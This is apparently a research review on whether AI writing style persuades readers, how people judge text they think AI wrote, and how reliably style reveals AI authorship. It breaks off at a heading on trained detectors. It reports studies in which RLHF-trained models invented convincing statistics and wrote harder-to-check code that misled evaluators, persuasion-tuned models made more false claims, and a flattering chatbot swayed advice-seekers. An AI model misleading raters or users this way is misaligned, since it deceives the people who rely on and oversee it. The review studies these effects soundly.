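Developers would have a strong reason to remove the style if it made people believe claims they would otherwise doubt. Chatbots are persuasive, but their style may not be the cause. A model arguing that the library should open on Sundays can produce visitor numbers and the costs in neighbouring towns within seconds, and it will also put them in confident, polished sentences, so either the evidence or the style could persuade the reader.

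One view is that the style itself persuades, because readers take polish and confidence as signs that the writer knows the subject. Another is that the information persuades and the style makes little difference. A plain version of the same argument should persuade fewer people if the first view is right, and about as many if the second is. Most experiments can't separate the two, because they compare models with people, who differ in both what they say and how they say it.

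### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

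| Human persuaders | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI was on average.

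In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. Among participants who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

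### How much a model says

The models' replies were also much longer and faster than the debaters', averaging 294 words and appearing in under a second, compared with 54 words and about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

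This result is hard to explain if the style is very persuasive, because restricting the models presumably left many of their habits of wording intact. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A 55-word reply has little room for a tricolon or a list, so the restriction may have removed some of the style along with the information.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between AI and people was no longer statistically significant, though the confidence intervals included differences of up to 3 points. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and persuaders who make more claims may also argue better in other ways.

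In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random for each conversation. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out the listener's own experiences. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per claim.

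Information in this sense is different from the noun-heavy grammar that linguists call informationally dense. The invented library paragraph is full of nominalizations but contains almost nothing a fact-checker could check. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, that paragraph should persuade few people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade in their 2025 study. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. A reward model worked better, adding 2.32 points for the open models. It predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind and picked the best one.

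The chosen replies led to only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to replies written under the same strategy. Still, the remaining gap is large enough that more relevant facts, a better response to the person's objections or more effective wording may also have contributed.

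Developers' ordinary post-training can also make a model more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. Its lead was largest when both versions had instructions to use information, and under those instructions the March version made more than 25 claims per conversation. The gain from post-training may therefore have come mainly from the information the model gave.

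The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. In fact-checks, 62% of the March version's claims were rated accurate when it had the information instruction, compared with 78% when it had another strategy. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the older one. For the open models, choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

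Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply more facts may make false claims because it runs short of true ones. Readers are bad at noticing these. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

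### The case for confident wording

Bakhshi gives a theoretical reason to expect the style to persuade. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to assert only what they have evidence for. A reader with this expectation will infer strong evidence from a strongly worded claim, and may then base further conclusions on the claim. This may explain why raters in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked more errors in assertive answers.

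*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides the main experimental support. Participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. Both kinds of persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

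| Share of answers correct | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Overall, participants chose an answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted the hedges (such as "maybe"), boosters (such as "deeply"), and maximizers (such as "completely" and "totally") in the chats. Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than people did but more maximizers, and participants complied more with persuaders who used more maximizers. Claude's maximizer rate was 0.15 higher on the study's scale, and each full point on that scale went with 10.4 points more compliance. A mediation analysis multiplies these two numbers, which gives about 1.5 points, or roughly a fifth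 of Claude's lead.

That product measures the effect of maximizers only if nothing else connects them with compliance. For example, a persuader who is sure of an answer may write "completely" and also give a better reason for it. Length is another possible connection, because Claude wrote about five times as many words per chat as the human persuaders. In an analysis that included both length and maximizers, the estimate for length was 4.8 points, more than three times the estimate for maximizers, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

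Other results cast doubt on maximizers as a general explanation. DeepSeek-V3 used them more often than Claude did, yet it was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than their human opponents, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where there may be little to say in favour of an answer, than in a 14-minute discussion of policy.

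Claude's lead in the quiz also shrank. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question. Participants more likely learned that their partner was unreliable than grew tired of its style, because compliance fell clearly only when Claude argued for wrong answers. A newer Claude model did count many more repeated rhetorical patterns in the AI chats than in the human ones, but tiredness with the style should have reduced compliance for right answers too.

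*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the persuasiveness of model-written and human-written messages, and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The results varied a lot between studies, and weak arguments could have cancelled out the benefit of a persuasive style, but a large advantage from style across topics and models would probably have shown up in the average.

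### Holding the content fixed

An experiment can test the style directly by giving readers the same content in different wording. Few studies have done this with human readers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) comes closest. In its experiment, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All four groups saw the same GPT-4o predictions. Three groups also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

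People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none. More persuasive wording did not increase this further, and the extremely persuasive version seemed to have less effect than the neutral one. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate, apparently because people also followed wrong predictions more often.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of the house style. GPT-4o wrote a new explanation for each tone, so the reasons could have differed as well as the tone. The extreme version included exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn when to ignore the explanations. Because GPT-4o wrote the neutral version too, that version may already have had much of the house style. A comparison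 with plain human prose might have come out differently.

Other studies vary the wording without measuring what people believe. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) presents the same proposition to language models, rather than people, with different tones and degrees of certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), people compared a human's and a model's wording of the same scientific finding, but they judged only which sounded more confident. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models improve people's argumentative texts, and models rated the new versions as more persuasive.

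Style is hard to separate from content because restyling a sentence can change what it claims. Suppose the plain version of the library argument is "Forty of the 200 people surveyed can't visit on weekdays, and Sunday opening would cost £9,000 a year." A styled version might begin "Sunday opening is not a luxury but a lifeline" and then give the same figures. But "lifeline" implies that those forty people depend on the library, which the survey doesn't show. Restyling can also make a claim more certain. Bakhshi contrasts a sentence saying that lost sleep "may impair" one kind of memory with a grander one saying that it damages attention and memory in general. The second sentence is more rhetorical, but its claim is also much broader and more certain.

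A good experiment would therefore start by having independent readers list what each version claims, and would discard pairs whose lists differ. It would also vary style and the number of facts separately. Each reader could see the library argument with either two facts or ten, in either plain prose or the house style, with neutral sentences added to keep the length equal. If style itself makes an argument more convincing, readers should find the styled version more convincing than the plain version with the same facts. The experiment could also show whether style matters more when there are few facts, as the quiz results tentatively suggest.

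Measuring persuasion requires readers' opinions from both before and after reading. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) uses this design with 7,996 readers of human and AI-assisted paragraphs, and includes paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as lighthouses, as a control. But AI assistance can change the opinion a paragraph expresses as well as its wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

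The experiment would also have to be large. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 estimates had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, with about 1,000 conversations for each human group. That margin is as large as the whole effect attributed to maximizers. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, reducing it to half a point would take about nine times as many conversations in each group.

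Asking readers what persuaded them is easier but less reliable. When the researchers restricted the models to human length and speed, participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7. This suggests that people valued the information. But in the charity experiment, participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about what might have led them to give, including emotion and anticipated regret. The researchers note that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

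### Convincing answers that are wrong

Preference training could make answers more convincing without making them more correct, since raters reward what looks right to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for coding problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

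| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

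The recognizable style accounted for little of what misled the evaluators. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had invented the statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Invented statistics don't fit neatly into either view of persuasion, because they persuade readers the way information does but are false.

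Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR conference's blog track. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models weren't given the passages. The model could rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training mostly rewarded arguments for sounding plausible.

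Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passages and had the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It no longer did, so the fall also depended on the older model or the lack of a reasoning step.

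*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training tools often cut long texts short, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. Their own evaluators had the passage, but only for three minutes.

The rerun doesn't show whether RLHF makes mistakes more convincing, because no people judged its output. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive than before when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts had been cut short in training.

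The original result is most credible where the reward can't detect errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. When raters judge a long medical or legal answer in a few minutes, their ratings may be closer to the flawed reward, which missed errors, than to the corrected one.

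## How readers judge a text they think AI wrote

A council officer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a resident's letter in favour of opening the library on Sundays might dislike the prose, trust the resident less, rate the argument as weaker, or become less willing to support Sunday opening. Any of these reactions can happen without the others, so the officer could dislike the prose and still conclude that the resident is right.

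Studies of AI authorship often measure only one or two outcomes, such as trust in the writer or the perceived accuracy of the text, which helps explain why some report a clear penalty and others report none. When people admit to using AI, others usually trust them less. Labeling a text as AI-written sometimes makes it seem less accurate, but has had little effect on readers' opinions about policy.

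### Labels on policy messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani et al., 2025) tested whether labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In July 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were not told who the author was. All rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

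Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made little difference:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against human label, among people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

The AI label probably reduced the message's effect by less than a fifth compared with no label. It may still have reduced the effect moderately compared with the human label, especially among older participants, for whom the difference was 3.1 points. The labels did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

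Even without a label, 31% of participants believed that AI had written the message, so the first comparison understates any effect of that belief. The word "expert" in the AI label may have offset some of the label's effect. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the effect was also small because the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. Readers can find a fact convincing whoever presents it, but a personal story might lose more of its persuasiveness if readers learned that AI wrote it.

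A British experiment from the same summer did find that an AI label lowered a text's perceived accuracy. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning about the policy than the other readers. The label did not significantly affect support for the policy.

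Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of the article, one that gave only the case for a basic income and one that gave both sides. The label did not hurt the one-sided version more, so readers did not seem to object to AI advocacy in particular. The label lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. This suggests that the penalty could shrink as people become more familiar with the technology, although they may also tire of it. Both experiments took place before many readers had learned to recognize the style, so repeating them in 2026 could give different results.

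Labels can matter more when people are deciding whether to follow advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. In another experiment, Böhm and colleagues found that an AI label made the source seem less competent but didn't change how good people thought the advice was or whether they intended to use it. The label may have mattered in the first experiment because readers who can't judge legal reasoning have to judge the adviser instead.

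An explicit warning may lower people's trust in an AI without reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people who received advice from a flattering chatbot. The two warnings that mentioned flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. The third, a plain notice that the adviser was an AI, did not significantly change trust.

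### Trust in a person who uses AI

Trust matters more between colleagues, or between a teacher and a student, than between a reader and the author of a policy message, whom the reader will never meet. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied people in such roles who disclosed that they had used AI for tasks ranging from writing messages to making art. Disclosure consistently lowered trust across 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, according to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People lose even more trust when someone else exposes their AI use, Schilke and Reimann write in an article on a University of Arizona website.

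Readers can lose trust in an author even when they find nothing wrong with the text. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers considered news articles labeled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they rated them accurate and fair. In research on headlines, readers seem to have taken the label to mean that AI had produced everything without human supervision. If so, readers distrust labeled articles partly because they assume no editor was involved, and a label saying that a journalist had checked the article might reduce trust less.

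Disclosing AI use sometimes raises trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted a research abstract more when they learned that a model had helped with it. Silence about AI often made them suspicious, even when a person had written the whole abstract. This may be because they already expected researchers to use AI, so they saw disclosure mainly as a sign of openness.

AI help can increase readers' trust in a writer when its use isn't disclosed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* measured this with a money game. Each of 802 readers received 20 pence and decided how much to give to the writer of a political paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so a reader who trusted the writer had a reason to give more. Readers, who were told nothing about AI, gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used it.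 The difference was 2.49 pence for paragraphs in which AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and 0.58 pence for those in which it had changed it least.

A resident who lets a chatbot polish a letter may therefore gain trust if they don't mention it, but lose trust if they do. This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, and readers who know this rely more on style to guess whether a text is AI-written.

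### Enjoyment and effort

Labels seem to have less effect on whether people enjoy a text. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told each one that a person had written it, that AI had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The label had no reliable effect on enjoyment, perceived originality or willingness to recommend the story. With only about 85 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

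People enjoyed a story more if they thought more effort had gone into it, even if they believed AI wrote it. The experiment didn't vary effort separately, so readers may have assumed that the stories they liked had taken more effort.

Readers also mention effort when they explain why their opinion of a text has changed. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants learned what share of a text AI had written and then described their reactions. Across six kinds of writing, 144 responses mentioned a loss of credibility and 87 mentioned better quality or readability. Reactions became harsher as the share rose. One participant, told that AI had written 70% of a text, complained of "barely any effort to proofread what the AI wrote". In emotional or personal messages, readers often saw AI authorship as a breach of what people owe one another.

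### Suspicion without a label

Most texts carry no label showing whether AI wrote them, so any suspicion has to come from the text or its setting. Readers may not suspect AI unless something prompts them to think about authorship. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users posts from before 2020 or versions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's Gemma 3 4B had revised. The revisions had no detectable effect on how trustworthy the posts seemed. When the researchers later asked which posts AI had altered, participants were right 49% of the time.

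Participants found posts more trustworthy when the revision prompts were more detailed, and they also identified those posts as altered more easily. They rated trust before anyone mentioned AI, so the features that later helped them identify a post had not lowered their initial trust in it, and may even have raised it.

Outside experiments, people ask on their own whether AI wrote a text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI text, and surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, emotionless writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotion.

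Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the contradiction to what each group expects. An encyclopedia should be neutral, so enthusiasm stands out there, while a neutral tone stands out in a message from a friend. On this account, readers often suspect AI because a text doesn't suit its situation, whatever features it contains. The Wikipedia evidence reflects a small number of people, since three editors placed about 70% of the notices. The reasons editors give have also become shorter, and a growing share only point to a community noticeboard.

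The survey included a conversation in which one person replies to another, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students understood this as dismissing or scolding the other person, not as a claim about who wrote the words. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) uses the term *enregisterment* for the process that makes such a remark possible. People repeatedly notice and comment on some features of language until those features come to stand for a type of speaker. The upper-class British accent acquired its meaning this way, through boarding schools, novels and newspapers. A feature can come to sound like ChatGPT in the same way, even if it is poor evidence that ChatGPT was involved.

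*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestsellers three stars or fewer. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in only 4.4% of these reviews, but in 35.1% (13 of 37) of the reviews of books about generative AI. Some used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing. Others meant it literally and gave specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist.

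Reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content, by 0.90 standard deviations, and about poor presentation, by 0.78. The data can't show whether shallow books made readers suspect AI or the suspicion made the books seem shallow. Suspicion did not necessarily lower a book's overall rating. The book most often accused of being written by AI averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

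### How often one phrase annoys a reader

In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two annotators labeled the same 1,000 uses of "rather than" with the source hidden, and one was annoyed more often than the other. Their annoyance reflects how much they liked the prose and may have nothing to do with suspicion that AI wrote it.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Uses from 2019 marked annoying | 1.6% | 0% |
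| Uses from 2026 marked annoying | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Chance that a paper with eight uses annoys | 62% | 50% |
| Estimated share of 2026 papers that annoy | 51% | 42% |

The third row repeats the earlier calculation for eight uses with each annotator's own rate. For the first annotator, the result is 1 − (1 − 0.115)^8, or about 62%. The estimate in the last row is lower because the number of uses varies between papers. Half of the papers contain six uses or fewer, and 6% contain none. A few contain dozens, which raises the average to eight, but the extra uses barely raise the estimate because those papers are already almost certain to annoy.

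These estimates would be too high if authors who used the phrase often also used it more carefully. They don't seem to, since in papers that used it at least 35 times, 12% of the uses annoyed both annotators.

Across the whole sample, the first annotator marked 91 uses and the second marked 66, but they agreed on only 19. About six would have matched by chance, so the annotators shared some triggers but not most. Nearly two-thirds of papers from 2026 probably contain a use that annoys at least one annotator.

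Both annotators co-wrote Zamaraeva and colleagues' paper and expected the recent uses to annoy them more. The sources were hidden, so they could not apply that expectation directly to individual sentences, but the task may have made them more sensitive to the phrase. In a later session with different sentences, the first annotator marked 17.9% of the 2026 uses as annoying and the second marked 5.0%. At eight uses per paper, those rates would mean that 79% of papers contain at least one use that annoys the first annotator and 34% contain one that annoys the second. The finding that about half of papers annoy each reader is therefore a rough estimate for two attentive specialists, and other readers could differ widely.

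The annotators also guessed whether a person or a model wrote other passages from the same papers. The first annotator's annoyance was unrelated to these guesses, and the second's was weakly related. Two colleagues who judged only authorship tended to see "rather than" as a sign of AI, although they could not tell GPT-written passages from human-written passages from 2019. Dislike of the phrase and suspicion of a model can therefore occur separately. The study did not test whether an annoying sentence made anyone doubt a paper's results.

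### Public accusations

Suspicion has larger consequences when people voice it in public. On May 17, 2026, Nike celebrated the tennis player Jannik Sinner in a post that included the words "This isn't just history", followed by an em dash and a pun on "his story". Many social media users accused the company of using AI, as Drucker (2026) reports in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, an article from Florida International University. Drucker doesn't say whether Nike had used AI. Advertisers used this kind of contrast long before chatbots did, so the sentence is weak evidence either way.

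According to Huxiu's *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (2026), a Chinese article about "not X but Y", the novelist Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette later released it in Britain. Readers suspected AI use because of the book's gaps in logic, exaggerated adjectives and groups of three. A YouTube review of the book, two hours and 40 minutes long, drew 1.95 million views. Hachette then cancelled the American edition. Ballard denies using AI to write the novel, blames an editor who revised it, and has said she will take legal action against that editor.

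Once readers suspect that a writer used AI, the writer has difficulty proving otherwise. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through detection software. The author produced 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans, but these did not remove the suspicion. Friedman points out that a writer can use AI at any stage of revision, so drafts can't rule it out.

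Some writers whom nobody has accused of using AI now change their style to avoid suspicion. Huxiu reports that the novelist Laura Brooke Robson avoids em dashes, groups of three and "not X but Y", and leaves in some faulty sentences and typos.

### Whether to discount an argument that sounds like AI

Suppose the letter to the council says that 40 of the 200 people surveyed can't visit the library on weekdays, and that Sunday opening would cost £9,000 a year. The strength of this case depends on whether the figures are right and whether the benefit is worth the money, not on who wrote the sentences. Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

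An argument's origin can still be evidence about its quality before anyone has examined it. In terms of probability, noticing the style should change a reader's odds that the argument is sound as follows:

odds after noticing = odds before × (share of sound arguments in this style ÷ share of unsound arguments in this style)

If people use chatbots equally often for good and bad arguments, the fraction is 1 and the style shouldn't change a reader's judgment of the argument. But chatbots make it easy to produce a letter with little content, so weak arguments may use the style more often. Suppose 60% of weak letters and 40% of strong ones sounded like AI. If a letter had an even chance of being sound, learning that it sounded like AI would lower that chance to 40%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for letters to a council. Dibia's finding about shallow content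 suggests that weak arguments do use the style more often, but those reviews measure only what dissatisfied readers perceived.

An officer with 500 letters and one afternoon could reasonably use writing style to decide which to read first. Once the officer has checked a letter's figures and followed its reasoning, the style adds almost no information about whether the argument is sound.

Readers often can't check the facts, so the reliability of the source matters more. In the experiments on political persuasion, models instructed to persuade with information made many false claims, so it is sensible to be as cautious about an unsourced statistic in AI-sounding prose as about one from a stranger. But distrusting everything with an AI label is a poor substitute for checking. The Debrief reports on a study in which disclosing AI authorship made correct information less credible and misinformation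 more credible, so the disclosure made readers' judgements worse.

Readers have more reason to discount a polished letter when they use it to judge how much the sender cares. Writing one used to take an evening, which showed some commitment. A chatbot can write 50 in a few minutes, so a council that counts letters to estimate demand should give polished ones less weight than it once did. It could instead ask residents to attend a meeting or answer a survey, which would show their interest more directly.

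But using a chatbot doesn't make an opinion insincere. In the trust game study, writers chose between their own paragraph and an AI version they could edit. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

The AI versions misrepresented how strongly people held their views. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme when they read the AI version. Apparent confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unsure, and by 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. Readers who suspect AI therefore have good reason to discount the confident tone, but less reason to discount the position or the reasons given for it.

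Linguist in the Wild objects to the advice to ignore style and "just focus on the content", because readers use phrasing to judge a writer's sincerity, competence and warmth. This objection is strongest for an apology or a condolence letter, where the personal effort is much of the message. It is weaker for a budget proposal, which would be equally useful whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

If readers can dismiss an argument by saying "this feels very chatgpt", they may say it mainly about arguments they already oppose. An experiment could test this by giving supporters and opponents of Sunday opening the same unlabeled letter and recording which group more often says AI wrote it.

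## Whether the style reliably identifies AI text

A council officer judging whether a chatbot wrote a letter may accept an AI-written letter as a resident's own work, or may accuse a resident who wrote every word. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that a reader or program wrongly calls AI-written. Claims of "99% accuracy" mean little without this rate, because a program can catch nearly every AI-written text by also flagging many human-written ones.

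The officer could rely on a single telltale sign, ask an experienced reader, or run the letter through a program trained to detect AI text. Researchers also count words across thousands of documents, which can show how common AI writing has become but not whether a particular text is AI-written.

### A single tell

Suppose that "not just X but Y" appears in 30% of AI-written letters and 10% of human-written ones. The council receives 1,000 letters, and chatbots wrote 100 of them. The phrase will appear in 30 of the AI-written letters and in 90 of the other 900, so only 30 of the 120 letters that contain it, or 25%, are AI-written. In general,

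confidence = (s × c) ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the share of all texts that are AI-written, c is the share of AI-written texts that contain the signal, and f is the false positive rate. Noticing the phrase raises the officer's confidence that a text is AI-written from 10% to 25%. The phrase is therefore evidence, but three out of four accusations based on it would be false.

A rarer tell can have a much lower false positive rate, but it catches fewer texts. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, the word *underscore* never appeared in the 691 statistics reports from 2021 and 2022, but appeared 35 times in the 758 reports from 2024 and 2025. Even if each use came from a different report, fewer than 5% of the recent reports contained the word, so a teacher relying on it would miss nearly all the AI use if AI use was widespread.

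Combining tells helps if they are independent. Two such phrases, each three times as common in AI-written letters as in human-written ones, would together raise the officer's confidence to 50%. But habits of style tend to go together, and someone who likes formal abstract nouns may well like tricolons too. The second tell then adds less than an independent one would. Any list of tells also soon goes out of date.

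### Experienced readers

Some people can combine such clues very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether a person or a model wrote nonfiction articles. Each of the five experiments used 30 articles from American publications such as the *New York Times* and 30 that a model had written from the same titles and subtitles.

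Four of the freelancers rarely used chatbots or never used them for writing. In the first experiment, they labeled 57% of the AI-written articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used chatbots for writing, judged all 300 articles and did far better without any training or feedback.

| Reader | AI-written articles caught | Human articles called AI |
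|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority misjudged only one article, which OpenAI's o1-Pro had written. Voting worked because the readers seldom made the same mistake. In the last experiment, for example, the first reader wrongly labeled 23% of the human articles as AI-generated, while the majority mislabeled none of them.

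Individual readers could do badly when the model changed. The second reader, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for AI text in the experiment that used Claude's writing. The third reader took informality as a sign of a human writer and caught only 17% of o1-Pro's articles.

The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, followed closely by formulaic structure, such as a vaguely optimistic conclusion, and by how original an article seemed. The inexperienced readers looked at vocabulary too, but treated any fancy word as suspicious. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which caused many of their false positives.

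No false positives among 150 human articles is impressive, but the true rate could still be as high as 2%. All the human articles were professionally edited journalism, and the models date from 2024. Short texts give readers much less evidence. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), ordinary readers judged tweets correctly 61% of the time when a standard chatbot model had written the AI ones. Their accuracy fell to 54% when the AI tweets came from a version fine-tuned for social media.

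### Trained detectors

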